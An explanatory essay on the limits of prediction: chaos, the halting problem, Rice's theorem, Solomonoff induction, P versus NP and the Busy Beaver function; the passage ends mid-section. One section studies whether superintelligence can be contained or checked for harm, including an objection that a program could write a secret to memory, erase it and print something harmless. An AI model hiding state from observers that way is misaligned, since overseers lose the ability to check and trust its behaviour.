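# What AI cannot predict: undecidability, intractable functions and cryptographic hardness

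## What can stop a predictor, and which of the obstacles are proved?

Computability theory and computational complexity theory are the branches of computer science that study what algorithms cannot do, or cannot do in a reasonable time. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Since the 1970s researchers have identified thousands of problems that algorithms can solve, but apparently only far too slowly, and cryptographers have built ciphers on functions that seem easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

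These limits bear on the common assumption that an AI with enough intelligence could predict almost anything. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, credit Pierre-Simon Laplace with the most famous statement of this idea. In 1814 he imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and was uncertain of nothing.

Suppose a courier starts her round at eight in the morning with forty parcels. An AI system far better than any human at forecasting has the addresses, the traffic data and a record of her last five hundred rounds, and it must predict which door she will go to next. What could make it fail?

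### Terms

A predictor is any procedure, learned or programmed, that outputs a guess or a probability for something it has not yet observed. The AI system and a colleague's rule that she always starts at the bakery are both predictors. Training from examples means adjusting a predictor until its guesses fit past cases, which here are the five hundred old rounds.

Entropy is the average number of bits of uncertainty in an outcome, given what the predictor knows. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it equals −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. If the courier turns left at a certain junction nine mornings in ten, and the predictor can't tell the mornings apart beforehand, her turn has about 0.47 bits. Entropy doesn't measure the work needed to compute an outcome. A far-off digit of pi has zero entropy for anyone who knows the definition of pi, but finding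 it may take a great deal of work.

A question is computable if some algorithm always finishes and answers it, however long that takes. Who wins at chess with best play is computable because the game tree is finite, though nobody has searched it to the end. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input length. Even a clumsy method can sort *n* addresses in about *n*² steps, which is efficient by this definition. Comparing every round trip from the depot through all the addresses is not efficient, because forty addresses allow about 4 × 10⁴⁷ trips and adding one more address multiplies that number by 41.

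P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can decide on every input, such as whether some route from the depot to the bakery is shorter than five kilometres. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. For example, if the question is whether some round trip through all the addresses is shorter than sixty kilometres, the certificate is such a trip, and the algorithm can check its length by adding up the distances.

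A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. It is hard in the average case if every efficient algorithm fails often on random inputs from a stated distribution. For example, a book of Sudoku puzzles is hard only in the worst case if one puzzle is very hard and the rest are easy, but it is hard on average if most of the puzzles are very hard.

### Four obstacles

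The AI may lack information. For example, the courier might toss a coin to choose between two streets, or her choice might depend on a tiny disturbance that no instrument detected.

There may be no algorithm to make the prediction. Turing's example was the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A courier could decide to visit the bakery first only if a particular program eventually stops, but she might then have as much trouble as the AI in working out whether to go there first.

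An algorithm may exist and take too long, as when the forecast depends on the truly shortest round through very many addresses.

Some functions are easy to compute but believed to be hard to reverse. A laptop can multiply two random 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

| Obstacle | Example | Theorem or conjecture? | Does more computing power help? | Does more data help? |
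|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A coin toss; a pinball after a dozen bounces | Theorem within a physical model; whether a real system fits the model is an empirical matter | No | Not with true randomness; with chaos a little, at a steep price |
| No algorithm | Whether an arbitrary program ever stops | Theorem | It settles more individual cases, never all of them | Perhaps in individual cases, never in general |
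| An algorithm, but too slow | Whether a round trip through *n* addresses fits a distance budget | Conjecture for this example; theorem for some harder problems | Somewhat, until the list of addresses grows | It can help on typical cases, not on the worst |
| Easy forwards, hard in reverse | Multiplying two large primes, against recovering them | Conjecture | Little on ordinary machines, since longer primes restore the margin; a large quantum computer would defeat this example | No; anyone can already make solved examples at will |

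### Chaos and the pinball table

Better instruments often can't make up for missing information, because in a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example that needs little more than school geometry.

A ball moves on a flat, frictionless table and rebounds perfectly from three round disks of radius *R*, which stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle with gaps of length *L* between them. Two possible paths of the ball, parallel and a tiny distance *d* apart, meet a disk at slightly different points, where the directions the surface faces differ by a small angle *dθ*. Since *d* = *R* cos *θ* · *dθ*, where *θ* measures how far off-centre the ball strikes, *dθ* is at least *d*/*R*. The rebounding paths diverge by an angle of 2*dθ*, so they are at least (2*L*/*R*) · *d* apart by the time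 they have crossed the gap.

With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, the error grows fivefold at every bounce. After twelve bounces, an initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, is 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. That exceeds the radius of a disk, so the predictor can no longer determine whether the ball will hit the next disk.

This calculation does not depend on the predictor's intelligence. The rules are simple and fully known, and Heninger argues that unlimited thought about them does not supply the missing decimal places. Better measurement helps, but the gains are small, and Heninger and Johnson describe them as logarithmic. Replacing a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre with one accurate to an atom's width improves precision ten-thousandfold but extends the prediction by only about six bounces.

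Heninger's limit of twelve bounces is less certain than he suggests. He bases the atomic limit on starting precision partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that limit seems too strict for a steel ball of about 80 grams. The principle alone would probably allow about ten more bounces. This hardly affects the argument, because even with a starting error ten million times smaller, prediction fails by about the twenty-second bounce.

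The argument establishes a limit on forecasting a single path. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations become worse than the historical average for the place after about ten days, but forecasters can still use that average. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its path is not, although in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably. The limit also applies to learning systems. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* criticises AI papers that overstate how accurately they forecast chaotic series.

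A planner can also avoid the chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back to them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this type, adds that control can replace prediction, since a fast enough vibration holds a double pendulum upright. It also objects that if chaos ruled out superhuman planners, the same argument would rule out human ones. This seems right as an answer to anyone who infers from chaos that a superintelligence could not outwit people, but it does not change the limit on forecasting the ball's path.

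Chaos in the traffic might make it impossible to know the minute the courier will arrive without preventing anyone from predicting which door she will go to next. Heninger and Johnson consider it partly unsolved whether chaos inside the brain affects choices like hers, though they think some important aspects of human behaviour are likely to be inherently unpredictable.

### P versus NP

Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some computable problems need exponential time. The open question concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It includes many practical problems of planning, packing and scheduling. Every problem in P, the class of problems that are easy to solve, is also in NP, but nobody has proved or disproved that every problem in NP is also in P.

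The courier's question about a distance budget is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. No one has found such an algorithm in decades of searching, and most specialists believe none exists. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that he had been 97 per cent confident that P and NP differ. He lowered this to 95 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long the hardest NP problems must take to solve. He raised it to 96 per cent in November 2026, when both companies released proofs that VP and VNP, algebraic analogues of P and NP, are different.

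Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* treats these results more cautiously, as claims that mathematicians are still checking, and explains why neither would settle the original question. The announced algorithms have other running times, but as an illustration, an algorithm that takes 2^√*n* steps is much faster than one that takes 2ⁿ, yet its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The algebraic result concerns how hard it is to compute a huge formula that encodes all possible tours at once, and finding a single short tour doesn't require computing that formula.

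P versus NP also matters for one-way functions, the formal version of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They can exist only if P ≠ NP, as the lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explain. If *f* is efficient to compute, finding an *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y* is an NP problem, because checking a proposed *x* only takes running *f*. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can therefore find *x*, so *f* is not one-way. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would guarantee that one-way functions exist, so assuming they exist goes further than assuming P ≠ NP.

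A proof settling whether P = NP might change less in practice than headlines suggest. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient by definition but is useless for any realistic input. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, similarly told Axios that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". The article also appeared as Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026).

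### Hard in general, and hard in this case

Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an investor's essay, argues that hard problems limit any AI, however clever, as they limit people. Its examples, all NP-complete, are finding the shortest tour, deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and choosing the most valuable items for a bag with a weight limit. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the particular cases an AI faces may be easier.

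The general travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, but researchers have solved a case with 24,978 stops. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through that many places in Sweden, 855,597 units long. By June, as Eurasia Review recounts, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so his was already known to be within 0.01 per cent of the shortest possible length. In May 2004, after computation equal to about 85 years on a single machine, they proved it optimal.

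In the technical sense, hardness is a property of an infinite family of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which. A program could also store the answers to any finite set of difficult inputs, even a large one, in a lookup table. A problem is therefore called hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm gives wrong answers on infinitely many inputs, though those inputs may be so rare that nobody ever encounters one.

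The average case is closer to what a forecaster cares about, but it is awkward to define. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, show why the mean running time is a poor measure. Suppose an algorithm needs *n*² steps on every *n*-bit input except one, where it needs 2ⁿ. Its mean running time is polynomial, because the slow input comes up on average only once in 2ⁿ draws. On a machine that squares all running times, the mean becomes exponential, though that change should not affect whether the algorithm counts as efficient. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this problem by requiring slower inputs to be rarer. An algorithm is polynomial-time on average if, for some constant *c* > 0, the chance that it runs for more than *T* steps is at most a polynomial in *n* divided by *T*ᶜ.

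NP problems might be hard in the worst case but easy on average. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, called the world in which this is true Heuristica. Hard instances exist there, but finding them is intractable. A schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that he cannot solve in a month. Bogdanov and Trevisan list whether P ≠ NP would rule out Heuristica as a major open question, and they review results showing that certain standard proof techniques cannot establish that it would. So even if P ≠ NP were proved, a predictor might still succeed on nearly every problem it meets.

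Average-case hardness holds only for a stated distribution of inputs, so a problem can be hard on random inputs and easy on those that arise in practice. Cryptographers deal with this by generating their own inputs, choosing keys at random. Impagliazzo explains that they need a way to generate instances that guarantees almost all of them are hard.

No such generator produces the courier's round. She follows habits and rules of thumb instead of working out the shortest route through forty addresses before she sets off. A predictor that has learned these from five hundred earlier rounds can predict her next stop without solving the travelling salesman problem. To protect her plans with computational hardness, she would have to add it deliberately, for instance by using a secret key to set the order of her stops.

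## What does the halting problem rule out?

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops, and otherwise it runs forever. It is often easy to tell which will happen. A program that adds two numbers and prints the sum halts, and a program that keeps adding 1 to a counter does not. It is harder to tell for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts only if a conjecture Christian Goldbach made in 1742 is false, so anyone who could tell whether it halts could settle the conjecture.

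The halting problem asks for a single program that decides all such cases. No such program exists, and the proof is short.

### The program that does the opposite

1. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, H always finishes. It prints "yes" if *p* halts on *x* and "no" if *p* runs forever.
2. The text of a program is a string of characters, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. A word counter can count the words in its own code.
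3. Use H to write a new program, Q. Given the text of a program *p*, Q first runs H to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text. If H prints "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", Q stops at once.
4. Now run Q on its own text. If H prints "yes", meaning that Q halts, then Q loops forever. If H prints "no", meaning that Q runs forever, then Q stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what step 1 supposed.

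The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it holds even if H is a neural network trained on every program ever written, however fast the computer running it. If H prints "no", anyone who knows how Q works can see that Q halts, and a programmer could add this answer to H by hand. But the corrected H is a different program, and the same construction produces a new Q on which it fails.

Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but that paper does not contain the word "halt", as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second question is equivalent to the halting problem, so Hamkins and Nenu think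 it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit. Stephen Kleene published the now familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

The theorem is about programs, so it limits an AI only if the AI cannot compute more than programs can. Fox (2024) defends this assumption using physics in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. An AI is a physical device, quantum mechanics seems to govern all physical devices, and an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum system, though perhaps exponentially slowly. The assumption is well supported, but it is a claim about nature that nobody can prove as a theorem.

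### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost every question about what a program computes. By Rice's theorem, if a property concerns only a program's input-output behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

For example, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions the question of whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. Suppose a program C could always answer this question. To find out whether some program M halts on an input *w*, we could write a new program that asks for a password, runs M on *w*, and checks the password only after that run ends. It accepts "swordfish" and rejects everything else.

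If M halts on *w*, the new program accepts exactly one input. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the password check and accepts nothing. We could therefore use C to determine whether M halts on *w*. Since no program can do this for every M and *w*, C cannot exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves the general theorem in the same way, replacing "accepts one password" with an arbitrary property.

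The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, not properties of how it is written or how it runs. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program's text is longer than a thousand characters, or whether the program stops within a hundred steps on a given input.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

A similar argument applies to a predictor that sees a sequence of bits one at a time and must guess the next one. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor eventually predicts correctly on every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that some program can print. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of learning from experience.

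*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first published in 2006) gives a simple version of the proof. For any computable predictor *p*, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the bits before it, so *x*₁ = 1 − *p*(nothing), *x*₂ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁), *x*₃ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁*x*₂), and so on. A program can print this sequence by running *p* and flipping each prediction, but *p* is wrong at every step.

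Suppose a predictor called Majority predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Majority predicts | Next bit of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence that defeats Majority is 10101..., a simple alternating pattern. Another predictor, Alternator, starts with 0 and then always predicts the opposite of the last bit. It gets only the first bit of this sequence wrong. But the sequence that defeats Alternator is 11111..., on which Majority makes only one mistake.

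The theorem shows only that each computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A different predictor could get every term of that sequence right by running the program that prints it.

Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, constructs a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then does no better than one that always gives each bit a probability of one half. If the predictor uses randomness, Legg's program simulates it to estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to predict, and prints that bit.

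A program needs a copy of the predictor, or access to its predictions, to print such a sequence. A person who hears a forecast and does the opposite uses the same method. The courier with forty parcels can't defeat the AI system this way if she has neither its code nor its forecasts, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the AI can't learn her ordinary habits.

### How complicated must a good predictor be?

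Legg also asks how much a simple predictor can learn. By his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. He measures the complexity of a sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes the same predictions.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. But Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have complexity of at least about *n*.

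The proof uses the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The predictor never learns this sequence, so if it can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one must have complexity greater than *n*. But a short program can print the sequence by running the predictor and flipping its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The predictor's own complexity therefore can't be much less than *n*.

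Predictors of about this size exist. Legg builds one that contains a single number, the count of programs up to length *n* that go on printing forever. It runs all programs up to length *n* in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then predicts using one whose output matches the observed sequence. No algorithm can find this count for every *n*, since otherwise a single computable predictor could learn every computable sequence.

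Legg then shows that mathematicians cannot prove how powerful the best predictors are. For any consistent formal system, such as a standard set of axioms for mathematics, a short program can search through all the proofs for one showing that some particular predictor learns everything up to complexity *n*, then print the first such predictor it finds. The program is short even when *n* is large, so if it found a predictor, it would be a short description of something that can't have a short description. No such proof can therefore exist above a certain *n*. Legg estimates that this limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

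These results seem to restrict actual AI systems very little. Modern neural networks have billions of parameters, so they may already be complex enough, and engineers don't usually wait for a proof before training them. Legg also shows that the sequences that require complex predictors take an extraordinarily long time to compute. If a program can print the *n*th bit of a sequence within 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*, then one fixed and fairly short predictor will learn that sequence.

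This predictor runs every program up to length *n* for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. By the fiftieth bit that could take about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, so for sequences anyone could actually produce, the obstacle is running time, not undecidability. Whether a fast version could exist depends on cryptography.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that does learn every computable sequence. It gives every computable hypothesis about how the bits arise a positive weight, and averages their predictions using these weights. After each bit, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

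For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, each with a starting weight of one half. The first is that every bit is 1, and the second is that the bits are fair coin tosses. Ten ones in a row have a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/1,024 under the second. After seeing them, the method gives the first hypothesis a weight of 1,024/1,025.

This works for every computable sequence because one of the hypotheses is the program that prints the sequence. That program has some starting weight *w* and gives probability 1 to every bit that appears. The weighted average therefore gives the observed bits together a probability of at least *w*, however many there are. That probability is the product of the probabilities the method gave to each bit in turn.

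If *w* is 1/1,000, the method can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less no more than nine times in the infinite sequence, because a tenth time would bring the product below 1/1,000. By the same reasoning, it can give the correct bit a probability below 0.99 only finitely many times. Its predictions therefore converge to the right answers, although nobody can tell from the bits alone when the last serious mistake has happened.

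Sterkenburg explains that if the bits are random but follow a computable probability law, the predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities. The method would learn that a coin is fair, but it couldn't predict the next toss.

In the best-known version, the weights come from program length. Suppose a universal machine, which can run any program, reads a series of coin tosses as its program. The method gives a string of bits the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. A program of *k* bits contributes 2⁻ᵏ to this probability, so short programs count for more. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) credits Solomonoff as the first to realise how important probability and information theory are to artificial intelligence.

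No program can carry out Solomonoff induction. Such a program would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, but it would fail on the computable sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what it predicts. Some programs stop printing, so calculating the total weight of those that print 1 next requires knowing which of the programs that fit the sequence so far will ever print another bit. That is a form of the halting problem.

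Running the programs for longer gives ever better lower estimates of the probability of any given string, but we never know how close they are. A prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimates can get worse before they get better. We have to stop at some point to get a prediction. Sterkenburg observes that if a program sets the stopping point, the result is again a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the ideal method does.

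### Cases that programs can decide

The halting problem becomes decidable if the question includes a deadline. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps. No computable rule can give every program a deadline long enough to settle whether it ever halts, because the longest running time among halting programs of a given size (closely related to the Busy Beaver function) grows faster than any computable function. But people usually want forecasts for a particular date, which sets a deadline.

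The problem is also decidable for some restricted kinds of program. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) gives the example of Turing machines with two symbols and two states.

Programmers use termination provers to find out whether software can get stuck in a loop. A termination prover looks for a proof that a program always halts or a proof that it can run forever. If it finds neither, it prints "unknown", so it doesn't have to decide whether every program halts, which the halting theorem rules out.

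Language models can do something similar. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for such provers. The models had to predict whether each program would halt on every possible input. Under the competition's rules, a correct claim that a program halts earns two points, and a false one loses 32 points. A correct claim that a program can run forever earns one point, but only with a valid proof.

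The researchers collected ten answers from each model for each program and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the competition, behind the prover PROTON.

The models were much worse at proofs. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that could run forever, it gave a valid proof only about 41 per cent of the time. All the models did worse on longer programs. The comparison with the provers is rough, because the models were not official entrants and used different amounts of computing power. The programs were public, so the models might have seen some in training, although Sultan and colleagues found that changing the names of functions and variables did not affect performance.

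These scores are compatible with the theorem. Sultan and colleagues note that the competition's programs resemble naturally occurring ones and were generally not designed to be adversarial. Q, by contrast, contains a copy of the program it defeats.

### Do most programs allow an answer?

The undecidable cases may be so rare that they hardly matter. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013), a result from 2006, proves a version of this for one kind of Turing machine, whose head moves left or right along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The tape has a left end, and the computation breaks off if the head moves past it. For these machines, a fast algorithm decides halting for a proportion of all *n*-state programs that approaches 100 per cent as *n* grows.

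The algorithm works because nearly all large programs crash before they halt or repeat a state. A random program with very many states is unlikely to return to an earlier state in its first few steps. Each time it enters a new state, it is equally likely to move left or right, so its head moves at random. A random walk that starts at the end of a one-way tape will eventually step off that end with probability 1, which crashes the program. The algorithm only has to run each program for *n* steps to detect the crash.

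The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, since the head then has no end to fall off. For those machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov can decide whether a program halts only if it contains no instruction to halt. The share of such programs is (*n*/(*n* + 1))²ⁿ, which approaches 1/*e*², or about 13.5 per cent. The stronger claim for two-way tapes was still open when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) revisited the question in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. They also considered programming languages in which programs are about as short as in any other language. In these languages, the fraction of programs that halt, among those up to a given length, does not approach any fixed value as that length grows.

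We can therefore infer little about the programs that people care about from a result about "most programs". Hamkins and Miasnikov use C++ as an example. Most strings of characters are not valid C++, so counting them as programs that do nothing would make almost every program trivial.

### Can anyone check whether an AI will cause harm?

In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume, for the sake of argument, a precise definition of harm. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. To find out whether a program *T* halts on an input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm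 if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so checking it for harm would tell us whether *T* halts. The harm-checking algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that Rice's theorem applies only to input-output behaviour, whereas intelligence probably depends on speed as well. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people might not have called it intelligent. Containment may also depend on more than outputs, because a program could write a secret into its memory, where an observer might read it, then erase it and print something harmless.

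Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle these questions. But the proof about harm doesn't use Rice's theorem, and it holds as long as running T in isolation harms nobody.

A more serious weakness is that the proof concerns a checker for all programs, while engineers can choose which program to run. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. But they argue that engineers can build AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and can require the systems to halt. The theorem also allows a checker that approves only programs that come with a proof of safety, though such a checker would refuse some harmless programs.

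Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and rejected it. They argue that formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. People would also want it to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change, which it could not do under such restrictions.

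Despite the halting problem, a system that can run any program may still have properties that are easy to prove. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose the dose for an infusion pump, but a separate ten-line program controls the valve and never releases more than 5 millilitres an hour. An engineer can prove that the limit holds by checking those ten lines and the valve, without predicting anything about the AI.

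But the pump is an easy case because the engineer can state the danger as a number and block it at a single point, although even 5 millilitres might be the wrong dose for a particular patient. If an AI system advises governments, the harm may depend on what people do with the advice years later, and nobody knows how to write a ten-line program that recognises harmful advice.

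## When is simulation the only way to learn the answer?

The obvious way to answer many questions is to run the process and see what it does. If the process is long, a predictor needs a shortcut. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2003), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, gives the example of finding where Earth will be in a million years. A formula gives the position directly, so nobody has to follow a million orbits. For some processes, no such formula seems to exist.

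### The Ackermann function

The Ackermann function is a common but poor example of an unpredictable process. Wilhelm Ackermann published the original in 1928, and Rózsa Péter and Raphael Robinson later simplified it to three rules for whole numbers *m* and *n*:

1. A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1.
2. A(*m*, 0) = A(*m* − 1, 1) if *m* is above 0.
3. A(*m*, *n*) = A(*m* − 1, A(*m*, *n* − 1)) if both are above 0.

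Rule 3 turns A(1, 1) into A(0, A(1, 0)). Rule 2 turns A(1, 0) into A(0, 1), which equals 2 by rule 1. So A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) = 3.

| *m* | A(*m*, 0) | A(*m*, 1) | A(*m*, 2) | A(*m*, 3) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | *n* + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | *n* + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2*n* + 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 | 2^(*n*+3) − 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65536 − 3 | 2^(2^65536) − 3 | a tower of *n* + 3 twos, minus 3 |

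A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, which would fill several pages. A(4, 3) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

The function is nevertheless computable. Every use of rule 2 or 3 leads to cases with a smaller *m*, or with the same *m* and a smaller *n*. Since *n* can't fall forever while *m* stays the same, *m* must eventually fall, and it can only fall a finite number of times. The calculation therefore always finishes, given enough time and memory.

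We can also predict facts about the values despite their size. For example, A(4, *n*) always ends in the digit 3. By rule 3 and the formula for row 3, A(4, *n*) = 2^(A(4, *n*−1)+3) − 3. Let T(*n*) = A(4, *n*) + 3. Then T(0) = 16, and T(*n*) = 2^T(*n*−1) for each later *n*. Every T(*n*) is therefore a power of two and at least 16, so it is a multiple of 4. If T(*n*−1) = 4*k*, then T(*n*) = 2^(4*k*) = 16^*k*, which ends in 6 because every positive power of 16 does. T(0) also ends in 6, so A(4, *n*) = T(*n*) − 3 always ends in 3.

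Similar arithmetic, simple enough for a schoolchild to follow, shows that every value after 13 in the row ends in 33. Someone who tried to find these digits by applying the three rules would never finish.

### The Busy Beaver function

The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, also grows very fast, but no algorithm computes it. Some Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols halt when started on a tape of zeros, and others run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) defines S(*n*) as the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

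No computable function is at least as large as S(*n*) for every *n*, because we could use such a function to compute how long to run any machine before concluding that it never halts, which would solve the halting problem. Radó proved the stronger result that the Busy Beaver function eventually exceeds every computable function, including Ackermann's.

Individual values may still be provable. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. The online collaboration bbchallenge began work on the problem in 2022 and in spring 2024 released a proof that S(5) = 47,176,870. Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified it. According to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a leading theory conference has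 accepted the paper on the proof.

The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Simulation is enough for those that halt, but it can't show that a machine runs forever. Some of the others fall into a loop that a program can detect. For nearly all the rest, Blanchard and colleagues used programs that look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set can never halt. Thirteen machines could not be decided by any of the programs and needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one by one.

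The six-state value, BB(6), is unknown. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a contributor raised the lower bound in June 2025 and raised it again nine days later. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* gives the current lower bound as 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). In the bound, 10↑↑8.10 is a tower of slightly more than eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third.

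On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, counting equivalent ones once. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour is equivalent to a simple calculation that starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by one and a half, rounding down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, but nobody has proved whether it does.

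A 25-state machine can search for an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture, so proving the value of S(25) would be at least as hard as settling the conjecture. A 748-state machine halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, those axioms can't prove their own consistency, so if they are consistent they can't prove the value of S(748).

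### The time hierarchy theorem

Even a computable question may have no fast method. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that algorithms can solve more problems when they have more time. In its usual form, if *t*(*n*) · log *t*(*n*) grows more slowly than *T*(*n*), then some yes-or-no question can be decided within about *T*(*n*) steps but not within *t*(*n*) steps. (Both functions must be reasonably easy to compute.)

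The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with a time limit added. It uses this question about a program *p* whose text is *n* characters long: does *p* answer "no" within 2ⁿ steps when given its own text as input? We can compute the answer by running *p* on its own text for 2ⁿ steps.

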